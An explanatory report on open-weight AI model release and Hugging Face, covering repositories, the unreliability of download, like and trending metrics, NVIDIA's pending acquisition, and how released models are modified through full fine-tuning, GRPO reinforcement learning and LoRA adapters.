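# Open Release of AI Models and Community Fine-Tuning on Hugging Face

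## Model hubs and what open release allows

A developer that has trained an AI model can keep it on its own servers and sell access to it, or publish the model's trained parameters for anyone to download. Publishing the parameters is called open release, and a model released this way is an open-weight model. Most of these models are published on Hugging Face, a model hub. A model hub is a public site where anyone can search for, download and upload models, datasets and demonstration apps. Large companies, university groups and hobbyists all publish there. Many people who download a model change it, usually by fine-tuning (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data), and then upload the result under their own names.

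People who praise or fear this traffic tend to combine three claims that need separate evidence: that community work makes models cheaper and easier to use, that it makes them better at particular tasks, and that it speeds up AI progress as a whole. A version of a model that fits on a laptop may be no more capable than the original, and a fine-tuned model can be very good at medicine without advancing the frontier of AI.

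### Weights, and what their holder can do

A language model takes in text converted to numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the predictions. The trained weights contain nearly everything that training produced, and they are stored as a set of files. For example, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*, 2026). The "27B" stands for 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common way of storing them, they take up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive.

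Someone who uses a closed model doesn't get the model's files. Their program sends a prompt to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to call another) and gets text back. The developer sees the request, sets the price and can change or withdraw the model. Someone who has the weights can do several things that a user of a closed model can't.

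People who download a model's weights can run it privately, so that no prompt leaves their own machines and nobody can cut them off. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla (the non-profit behind the Firefox browser), cites an example from 12 June 2026, recounted in @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). A US export order required Anthropic to stop serving its model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, Americans included, and businesses lost the model without notice. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and chose the example accordingly, but downloaded weights would have kept working. @IT also describes firms in places that restrict hosted AI services. These firms forbid their staff to use a developer's hosted service but continue to run the same developer's weights in-house.

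Open release lets researchers inspect a model. With the weights, they can record what happens in every layer while the model runs, whereas API customers see only its outputs. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can train the model further on any data, for any purpose. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide what data to accept, and the customer normally can't download the finished model.

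People who download a model can republish it, changed or unchanged, if the licence allows, and sometimes they do so when it doesn't. This also makes open release hard to reverse, because copies remain on other people's disks even if the developer deletes its own page.

Whoever holds the weights also has to run the model. In the developer survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% of 1,411 respondents named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named any other. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) and Mozilla's announcement report that an earlier edition found 51% of developers using open models had got them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla attributes the gap mainly to missing operational tools and lack of trust inside organisations, and only secondarily to the models.

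### Open weights are not open source

Headlines and many developers call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. In *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, a talk that the OSI hosted, Toscano distinguished three terms that people mix up. "Open access" means that the public can get at the model in some form. "Open weights" means that the public can get the trained parameters. "Open source" requires both, plus code, data and a licence that together guarantee the four freedoms to use, study, modify and share the system.

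The OSI's definition is a little less strict about data than that summary suggests. It requires information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the dataset itself, parts of which the developer may have no right to distribute.

Hardly any prominent developer meets even this requirement. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe. Mozilla prints a ten-point OSI definition beside this result, but those ten points are the older definition for software, which has no clause on training data. The requirement the sixteen fail comes from the 2024 AI definition. The finding covers only the sixteen releases Mozilla chose. A public consortium in Switzerland did publish weights, data and training code together for a national model it trained on public supercomputers.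 Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) calls this unusual. Developers probably withhold the recipe because they worry about copyright claims over the training text and don't want to help rivals.

Without the recipe, outsiders can adapt an open-weight model, but they can't rebuild it from scratch or easily check what went into it. In particular, they can't easily check whether the training data included the questions of a public test, which matters to anyone who wants to know if a fine-tuned version really improved. Some licences add further restrictions. Tech.eu gives the example of Mistral Medium 3.5, from the French company Mistral, whose weights come under a modified MIT licence with a revenue-based exception. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that public availability does not necessarily imply meaningful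 openness.

### Inside a repository

Each model on the hub has its own repository, which Hugging Face describes in its documentation as a version-controlled folder. It is built on Git, the system programmers use to track changes in code, so every upload is recorded and anyone can go back to an earlier version. Git works poorly with very large files, so Hugging Face stores those through a system called Xet, which splits them into chunks.

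The weight files take up nearly all the space. Uploaders usually split a large model into several files, most often in a format called Safetensors, which Hugging Face describes as a "safe way to store/distribute neural network weights". A Safetensors file contains numbers and their labels, not code, whereas an older format common in Python can run code on the user's computer when the file is opened.

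The weights come with a configuration file, a short text file that records the type of network, the number of layers and their width. A program needs this file to assemble the weights, which are billions of numbers, into a network. A few more files hold the tokenizer, the table used to split text into numbered fragments and turn numbers back into text.

The model card is the page a visitor reads first. Hugging Face intends it to tell users about a model's limitations and biases, but the uploader writes it, so it can be anything from a full technical report to nothing at all. The card's file begins with a block of metadata in a fixed format, including details such as task, language and evaluation results. The site's search filters depend on this metadata.

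Uploaders can also declare a licence in that block. Toscano collected the metadata of about 20,000 models found by searching for "open" or "open source". Nearly 60% of the models labelled open had no licence, which leaves users unsure what they may do with them. He described his sample as about a tenth of the hub, but the hub had around two million models at the time, so the sample was closer to 1%. Because he selected models using those search terms, the rate across the whole hub could differ.

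Someone who uploads a modified model can use metadata tags to name the base model and state whether they fine-tuned it, trained an adapter for it (a small set of extra weights that sits on top of the original), quantised it (stored the weights with fewer bits) or merged it with another model. The hub uses these tags to build family trees, which let researchers count the models derived from each base. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts them to find out which models serve as bases for fine-tuning. Because the trees depend largely on uploaders' own declarations, the count misses models whose uploaders leave the tag out, whether through carelessness or to hide where a model came from.

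Datasets have the same kind of repository, with a dataset card in place of the model card and a viewer for browsing the contents online. A program can also stream a dataset that is too large for the user's disk. Robotics was the second most popular category in 2026, after text, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), which draws on Hugging Face's autumn report. Thousands of people record and upload telemetry from their own robots, and the number of robotics datasets grew fifteenfold within a year. Two robotics datasets, one from the company AgiBot and one from Peking University, each passed 900,000 downloads in thirty days.

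Spaces are small web apps that run on Hugging Face's servers. A developer writes a simple interface around a model, often with a Python toolkit such as Gradio, and visitors can try the model in the browser without installing anything. Apps that need a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models) can use one temporarily while handling a request.

### From the search page to a running model

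Someone who wants to download Qwen3.8-27B to their own computer can find it in Hugging Face's list of models, which the site sorts by recent activity by default and users can filter by task, language or licence. The model's page includes its model card and files. Some repositories are gated, so users must log in and accept the uploader's conditions before downloading.

She could download the files by hand, but most people use a program. With Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, she gives the repository's name in a line of code. The library downloads the configuration, tokenizer and weight files and keeps them in a local cache for later runs. It then builds an empty network from the configuration, loads the weights and moves the model to the GPU if there is room. When she types a prompt, the tokenizer turns it into numbers and the network returns probabilities for the next fragment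 of text. The program picks a fragment, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Most home users get stuck on memory, because an ordinary gaming card does not have the 54 gigabytes the model needs at sixteen bits per weight. At four bits, it needs about 13.5 gigabytes, which many cards have, so she will probably go back to the hub and pick a quantised copy. Programs such as llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio can download copies in a suitable format directly from the site. People with no connection to Alibaba often make these copies, which add nothing to what the model can do but make it small enough for her to run.

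### The company, its size and its sale

Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, three French entrepreneurs, founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016 to make a chatbot app for teenagers, and named the company after an emoji. After open-sourcing the model behind the chatbot, they shifted the company to building tools for other developers. One of these was Transformers, a library that lets programmers download, train and run models of many different designs with nearly the same few commands. It gave researchers a reason to put their models where its users could load them. By August 2023, investors including Google and NVIDIA valued the company at $4.5 billion.

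On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised that the site would remain open to the entire AI field. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026), Delangue told reporters that the company had turned down many earlier offers and that "the planets aligned" this summer.

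As of mid-November, the sale had not closed and was still expected to close in the first half of 2027. In late October, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said US Justice Department officials had asked whether the deal would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, in a story NDTV carried as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries often lead to nothing. On 12 November, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned with immediate effect. He had been the deal's most visible champion and had publicly urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. According to Pragya (2026), in *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, Delangue vowed to keep working for open AI whatever happened at NVIDIA, but Hugging Face gave no details on the deal's status or its talks with the interim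 chief executive, Colette Kress.

The latest count of the hub's contents comes from Hugging Face's half-yearly report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), published on 30 November. According to summaries of the report by IT之家 and 凤凰网, the site holds more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, and gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026. Public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and July, according to an earlier Hugging Face report summarised in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Models therefore seem to account for well under half of the new repositories.

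Other figures don't quite match. In its September announcement, NVIDIA gave 18 million users and over 3 million models but only 500,000 datasets, which was Hugging Face's own number for 2025 and looks out of date. All these counts come from the company or its prospective buyer, and both benefit from large totals. The model and dataset figures also count repositories, so ten people who each upload a quantised copy of one model add ten to the model count.

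### Agents and their parts

The hub also carries parts for agents. An agent is a system in which a model takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. If asked to fix a bug, the model writes a command to open a file, and ordinary software runs the command and returns the contents. The model then proposes an edit, the software applies it and runs the tests, and the process repeats until the tests pass or somebody stops it. The model produces only text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. Mozilla describes the harness as the layer that determines what an AI system "can see, remember, and do". Help Net Security lists tools, memory, the environment where commands run, and permissions among its contents. According to Mozilla, changing the harness can affect performance more than changing the model, so an agent's better score may not come from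 its weights. Developers can share the harness separately from the model. They can also share other components separately, such as a screen parser that converts a screenshot into a list of buttons and text fields, a model fine-tuned to call tools in the right format, or a training environment in which an agent practises a task and receives a score.

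## Download counts, likes and the trending list

Hugging Face shows how many downloads each model had in the past 30 days and how many users have liked it, and it sorts its default list of models by a trending score. Visitors rely on these numbers to decide which models to look at, and journalists and researchers use them to judge which models matter. All three measure something narrower than their names suggest, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

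### What counts as a download

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for one small file in its repository, because counting every file would record a single download many times. By default this is the configuration file, config.json, according to the Hugging Face documentation page *Models Download Stats*. Some software libraries use a different file. For adapters, for example, the site may count requests for adapter_config.json.

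The site counts both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which return only information about it, such as its size and version. A program can send a HEAD request just to check that the copy on its disk is current, so the count can rise when nobody has downloaded any weights. Repeat requests for a model count each time. The rule for datasets is stricter. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, everything that one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as a single download.

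Automated requests probably inflate download counts the most. Many programmers have a server that rebuilds and tests their software whenever somebody edits the code. If one of the tests loads a small model, the server may download that model dozens of times a day. In *The ATOM Report*, Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand list this automated testing, along with bots and repeated downloads, among the reasons downloads exceed actual use, particularly for small models. An extreme example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, years-old model that converts text into lists of numbers so that search software can compare passages. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, it had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. That is about 85 a second, and few of them can have involved a person choosing a model.

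The count can also be too low. A company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand servers adds one download. Hugging Face doesn't count use of the copies that cloud services keep, or downloads from other hubs, such as ModelScope in China. Some models show no downloads even though people are using them. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* lists the usual causes, such as a repository that lacks the file whose downloads the site counts, or a program that fetches only the weights and not that file.

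The rules also make some comparisons unfair. Programs such as llama.cpp use GGUF, a format that packs the weights and everything else a program needs into one file. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file a user downloads. A repository may offer the same model at ten levels of quantisation, so copying the whole repository adds ten downloads, although Hugging Face says most people take only one file. An official release that stores its weights in the usual way gets one download per request for its configuration file, however many weight files it has.

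Hugging Face sometimes revises the totals. In June 2026 a developer who recorded all-time downloads every day noticed that they were falling, which a running total shouldn't do. In the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, the developer reported that Qwen3.5-4B had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 6.7 million to 6.0 million. Hugging Face staff replied that they knew about the issue and were working on it. In another Hugging Face discussion, a user asked whether the counter was broken because a model showed 758 million downloads in a month. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, Hugging Face researcher yjernite explained that the count depends on choices such as how to treat cached copies, virtual machines whose addresses keep changing, and downloads that the site later identifies as spam.

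Download counts still give some indication of use. Lambert and Brand found the same broad trends in the other usage data they could get, such as traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' prompts to hosted models. One exception they found was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which reached 27.2% of the open-model text that OpenRouter handled within about a month of its release but had a far smaller share of downloads. A tenfold gap in downloads between two models of similar size probably reflects a real difference in use, but a gap of ten per cent could come from how downloads are counted.

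### Likes and the trending score

A logged-in user can like a model by clicking a button on its page. The user doesn't need to have run the model, and the like counts toward the total for as long as the model is online, unless the user withdraws it. Hugging Face's *Models* page of 28 October 2026 included a translation model from Tencent with 232 likes and only 165 downloads, so at least some of the people who liked it can't have downloaded it from there.

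Hugging Face's default list of models is sorted by "Trending", not by total likes or, as people often assume, by downloads. On 28 October, a 40-billion-parameter model called flint was first with about 14,000 downloads in the past 30 days and 1,110 likes, while Qwen3.8-27B was ninth with 7.5 million downloads and 18,600 likes.

EconoTimes' *Tencent model tops Hugging Face trending list with score of 316* (2026) describes the list of 20 November, which shows the same pattern and includes scores. Tencent's Hy4-flash, uploaded three days earlier, came first, and six of the top ten models were less than two weeks old. The table gives some of the entries, with a dash where EconoTimes printed no figure.

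| Model | Trending score | Downloads in past 30 days | Likes since upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-flash | 316 | – | – |
| Haru-4B | 309 | – | 3,681 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 238 | 6.6 million | 20,709 |
| MiniMax-H3-Image | 198 | 821,710 | – |
| LTX-2.5 | 184 | 2.9 million | 12,765 |
| Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF | 114 | 7.1 million | – |

The last row lists a set of quantised copies of Qwen3.8-27B from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and fine-tuning models. The set had the most downloads in the table and the lowest score. Its small lead in downloads over Alibaba's original may not mean much, because the site counts GGUF files differently. EconoTimes left out three models marketed as "uncensored" or similar, so its ranking is incomplete.

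Anyone can read a model's trending score in the "trendingScore" field of Hugging Face's API, one of the fields listed in a quotation in the forum thread *Model download statistics*. In *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a user asked how the score is calculated, and the only reply guessed that the formula was "probably not publicized". EconoTimes describes the score as a measure of recent likes and activity on the site, not of quality. The most specific account is in *Trending repositories on Hugging Face*, the description of a dataset that recorded the list every day. In it, Lesage, a Hugging Face employee, wrote that trending reflects the likes users gave in the last week, and warned that some people might be tempted to fake them.

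His description is undated, and the November numbers suggest that it no longer holds in its simplest form. Haru-4B went up on 12 November and had 3,681 likes by 20 November. If its score of 309 were a plain count of the past week's likes, more than 3,300 likes would have had to arrive in roughly the first day. More likely, Hugging Face uses a shorter period, gives older likes less weight, or ignores some likes. It hasn't published the period or the weights, and outsiders don't know what "activity" includes besides likes, whether downloads count, or how the site filters out fake accounts. Old models can still make the list. Meta's sam3, last updated in November 2025, was among the first thirty models on 28 October.

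### Where the downloads go

A small number of models get most of the downloads. According to Hugging Face's spring report, published in March 2026, the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. In the company's summer figures, as relayed by theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The two findings are consistent. The site has 2.96 million models, and 1.5% of that is about 44,000, so a few hundred models get half of the downloads, tens of thousands get nearly all the rest, and almost three million share what remains.

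The two reports give different figures for that remainder. The spring report put about half of all models below 200 total downloads, and the summer figure was 85.6%. Neither Hugging Face's spring report nor theCUBE Research's account explains the difference. A surge of new, unused uploads can't explain it, because new uploads don't reduce the number of older models that have already passed 200 downloads. The figures imply that roughly a million models had 200 or more downloads in the spring (half of about two million), but only about 430,000 did in the summer (14.4% of 2.96 million).

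Hugging Face must therefore have changed either the set of models it measured or the way it counted downloads. The company may have removed automated traffic from its totals between the two reports. A crawler that requests every configuration file on the site a few hundred times would push a rarely downloaded model past 200 downloads but barely change a popular model's total, so removing those requests would mostly affect the least downloaded models. The falling totals of June 2026 would fit this explanation, but Hugging Face hasn't confirmed it.

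The summer figure is easier to believe. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, found that more than 90% of models get 15 downloads a month or fewer, and at that rate a model needs over a year to reach 200. Their figure of 0.0015% for the share of models that account for 95% of downloads looks wrong. On a site of two million models, that would be 30 models, which can't be right if the top 200 take only half. They may have printed the fraction 0.0015 as a percentage, because 0.15%, or about 3,000 models, would agree with Hugging Face's figures.

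The most downloaded models are mostly small and old. According to theCUBE Research, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among repositories that declare a size, and no model published in 2026 reached the year's top 25 by downloads. Only one model appeared in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. People like the big new releases, but existing software keeps downloading the small models that programmers built into it years ago.

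### How long attention lasts

Interest in a typical new release peaks almost immediately and then fades. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, a study by Choksi and colleagues cited in the spring report, found that engagement lasted about six weeks on average. The duration varies a lot, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has lasted for years. Still, a count taken in a model's first month is a poor guide to whether anyone will be using it in its sixth month.

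Age and size make raw download totals hard to compare. A model released in 2024 has had two more years to collect downloads than one released this autumn, and a model that runs on a laptop will be fetched far more often than one that needs a rack of servers. Lambert and Brand designed the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to correct for both:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D(m, t) is the number of downloads model m had t days after its release. C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest download count among leading models in the same size class, b, at the same age. A score of 1 means that the model has as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its class had at that age. There are seven size classes, from under 1 billion parameters to over 250 billion, and Lambert and Brand calculate scores at seven ages between 7 and 365 days. They use the tenth-highest count instead of the average because one extremely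 popular model can raise its class's average about tenfold.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had about 751,000 downloads 14 days after its release. The tenth most downloaded model of 1 to 5 billion parameters had 84,000 at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 8.93. By day 60 it had 6.3 million downloads, but the tenth model's figure for that age was 1.5 million, and Qwen3.5-4B's score had fallen to 4.09. Its relative lead over comparable models was shrinking even though its downloads were still growing quickly, which can't be seen from the raw count alone.

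RAM also shows whether a model stays in use after its launch. MiniMax M2.1 scored 4.16 after a week but only 0.78 after 90 days. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.19 after a week and 20.31 after 180 days, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 started at 1.64 and rose to 9.55 by day 90. GPT-OSS 120B had 37.8 million total downloads by May 2026, which models of its size rarely approach, though the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had 175 million.

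The correction also makes small models look less dominant, since they top the charts partly because developers release so many of them. After allowing for this, the spring report found that a typical top-ten model of 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times the downloads of one above 100 billion. RAM still has the faults of the download counter, so a model's score rises if test servers fetch it far more than its rivals. The metric also covers only models that generate text, which leaves out the search models at the top of the download chart.

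### Whether popular models are better

Two studies from 2026 bear on whether users can treat popularity as a sign of quality. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for what popular models have in common. They collected the records of 2.67 million public models on 28 February 2026 and dropped those that were less than six months old, were smaller than about 300 megabytes, or had fewer than two likes. Of the 967,002 models that were old and large enough, only 66,909 (7%) had at least two likes.

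They recorded 31 features for each of these 66,909 models, such as model card length and number of files, and compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%. They ran the comparison separately for downloads and likes because the two rankings agree only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

Documentation was the most consistent difference between popular and unpopular models. When Wu and colleagues ranked models by downloads, the popular ones had model cards with a median of 451 words, against 234 for the unpopular ones. When they ranked by likes, the medians were 483 and 240. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and to code on GitHub. Quantised copies made up 14.7% of the most liked models and 31.1% of the least liked, but their share hardly differed between the most and least downloaded. People evidently use quantised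 copies, such as Unsloth's copies of Qwen3.8-27B, without feeling that they deserve a separate like.

Wu and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell popular from unpopular models using these features. Given one of each, it picked the popular model about 86% of the time when popularity was measured by downloads and 85% when it was measured by likes. But it found only 44% of the most downloaded models when it had to pick them out from all the others. Its accuracy also dropped when they trained it on models from one kind of contributor, such as companies, and tested it on models from another.

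Wu and colleagues stress that their study is observational, so it doesn't show that a longer model card brings more users. A well-known company will tend to have a large audience, a good model and somebody paid to write the card. The study also doesn't show that popular models are better, because none of the 31 features measures a model's performance. The closest is whether the uploader reported any test results.

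Kahana and colleagues tested the models directly. They took four families, each consisting of an official release and the versions people had made from it: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. From each family they chose the 300 most popular fine-tuned versions and 100 at random, and did the same for adapters where enough existed. Many failed to download or run. They tested the remaining 2,026 on 2,500 questions, divided equally among science, common sense, general knowledge, programming and school mathematics. Models in one family are the same size and cost about the same to run, so the comparison shows differences in ability rather than expense.

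A model counted as a "hidden gem" if it was outside the top 1% of its family by downloads, inside the top 1% by score, and better than every model in the popular group. The study found one in every family, on each of the five subjects and overall. In mathematics, the best Llama model scored 96.0%, against 83.2% for the official version, and the best Mistral model scored 80.7%, against 40.6%.

These gains are less surprising than they look. The Llama model that scored 96.0% was NVIDIA's own mathematics version, and its model card reported its result on the same test, so it was not the work of an unknown hobbyist. The study also reports several gains of only one or two points, some of which may be luck. With 500 questions per subject, a model that would normally get 80% right can easily score two points higher or lower by chance, and the best of several hundred models is likely to have been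 lucky. Some models may also have scored high because their makers trained them on the test questions or close copies of them. This could explain part of even the gains of 13 and 40 points, which are too large to be luck.

The average scores over all five subjects give a more balanced picture:

| Family | Model picked at random | Best official version | Best model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
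| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

Kahana and colleagues correctly conclude that users are failing to find the best models. But picking a version at random instead of by popularity would do much worse, losing between 11 and 18 points. The best official version ranked about 30th among some 650 Qwen2.5-7B models and 62nd among 280 Mistral ones. Popularity therefore works well for avoiding bad models but not for finding the best one, especially for a specific task or when the official release is weak, as Mistral's was here. The random picks came mostly from the more popular versions, so the less popular models that make up most of the site may be even worse, or may include better ones that nobody tested.

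Users can't easily find these models by reading model cards, either. Of the 24 best performers, 19 had no performance figures on their cards, and three more had figures only for unrelated tasks. Testing every version thoroughly would take too much computation, so Kahana and colleagues tried a tournament. They gave each model in a family about 30 questions, kept the best 100, and tested those on progressively more questions. With an average of 50 questions per model, this typically found one of the top three or four. A company that depends on a small model could run such a search, but most users won't when they can easily download the official version.

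### From visibility to downloads to derivatives

Popularity on the site is probably self-reinforcing. On 28 October the default page showed 30 of 3.19 million models. Visitors who see a model there may like it, which raises its score and keeps it on the page, or download it, which moves it up the list for anyone who sorts by downloads. Some of those who download it publish modified versions, which can enter the trending list themselves and lead visitors back to the original. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 was second on the 28 October page, and three modified versions of it were further down. Modified versions published as adapters also raise the original's download count directly, because anyone who runs one has to download the base model too. News stories about the ranking, like the one in EconoTimes, bring more attention, and all these benefits give people a reason to fake a high rank.

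A model could also rise on all these measures without any feedback. When a famous company releases a good model, the announcement alone can bring likes, downloads and derivatives in the same week. The finding that interest peaks almost at once fits this explanation at least as well as it fits feedback, because a strong feedback loop should make interest build for a while.

Nobody appears to have measured the loop causally. Wu and colleagues looked at which features go with popularity, and Kahana and colleagues compared popularity with test scores, but neither group varied what users saw. Hugging Face could run such an experiment by shuffling the list for a random share of visitors. Outsiders with regular snapshots of the site could compare models that just made the first page with those that just missed it. The 30th and 31st models should be about equally good, so if the 30th then gained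 many more downloads and derivatives, its place on the first page would be the likely reason.

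## How a released model is modified

People modify a released model in two main ways. Some train it further on their own examples or tasks, which usually takes a lot of memory. Others only do arithmetic on the finished weights, either rounding them to make the model smaller or blending several versions into one. An ordinary computer can often do this in minutes.

### Full fine-tuning on examples

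Somebody who wants to fine-tune a model starts with a set of examples, each consisting of a prompt and the answer the model should give. A training program runs an example through the model, which gives a probability for every possible next fragment of text, or token, at each point in the answer. The program then computes a loss, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the right tokens:

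loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th of the answer's T tokens. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 25% adds 1.39 to the sum, and one to which it gave 50% adds 0.69. The program calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly (the gradient), then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls the step size. Repeating this over thousands of examples produces a complete new set of weights, as large as the original.

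Memory is the main obstacle to full fine-tuning. In the usual set-up with Adam, the standard optimiser (the part of the program that decides how each training step changes the weights), every parameter needs a two-byte weight, a two-byte gradient, a more precise four-byte copy of the weight, and two four-byte running averages computed from past gradients. That comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or about 430 gigabytes for a model with 27 billion parameters. The two-byte weights alone take up 54 gigabytes. Storing everything takes at least six data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the intermediate results for the texts being processed. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a similar ratio, with full fine-tuning usually needing about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

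Computing time is less of a problem. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training on ten thousand examples of a thousand tokens each would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one modern data-centre GPU could do in roughly an hour if the model fitted on it.

Full fine-tuning can change any weight, so it can damage abilities the model already had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) lists several studies in which models forgot earlier knowledge and reasoning skills because their trainers did not control the mix of data. To prevent this, trainers commonly add general examples to the specialised ones. With too few examples or too many passes over the data, the model may also memorise the answers and do no better on new questions.

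### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

For some tasks it is easier to check an answer than to write a good one. A program can compare an answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives satisfied constraints, valid proofs and simulator scores as further examples. In reinforcement learning on such tasks, the trainer supplies questions and a checking program, and the model produces the answers it learns from.

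*ReSyn* (2026) describes the training loop. The program picks a question and has the model write several answers. The checker gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and moves on to the next question.

The most common algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which judges each answer against the others in its group. As *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the program subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread:

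Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The program pushes the model strongly toward the two right answers and weakly away from the six wrong ones. Older methods trained a second model to estimate the expected reward, and GRPO saves memory by using the group average instead. The model in training still needs 16 bytes per parameter.

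If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is especially common when the subject or style of reasoning is new to the model. The method is also slow, because the model must write each answer in full to receive a single reward. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, or about 320,000 answers.

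A checker that looks only at the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested for this by cutting the model's reasoning short to see whether its answer changed, and by having a second model work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It concluded that rewarding correct answers is not enough to produce reasoning that affects the answer or that others can verify.

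Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@k of 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 5% for one attempt and 99.4% for a hundred. Training that raises that 5% to 60% helps anyone who asks once, but hardly improves the result over a hundred attempts. If training also makes the model stop using an unusual approach that sometimes solved a different problem, the model's score over a hundred attempts can fall.

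*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern and concluded that the trained models stayed within the limits of their base models. According to the summary in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), the trained models often did better than their base models when k was small and worse when k was large.

Others have found exceptions. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training in stages brought a model to a 100% full pass rate on one family of programming puzzles. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models can learn to chain steps they could already do separately, which produces solutions that the base model did not find. These results are compatible with the sceptical ones, since training can build on steps that a model can already solve. But several of the exceptions come from artificial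 puzzles whose difficulty the researchers controlled. Someone who runs GRPO on a public set of maths problems will probably get a model that is right more often on the first try but has few new abilities.

### LoRA adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) cuts the memory needed for training by leaving the original weights alone. The trainer freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

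W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r sets the size of the small matrices, and α is a scaling factor the trainer chooses. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Their product has the same shape as W and can change every entry, but each row of the change must be a weighted sum of the 16 rows of A. At rank 1, every row of the change is a multiple of the same row.

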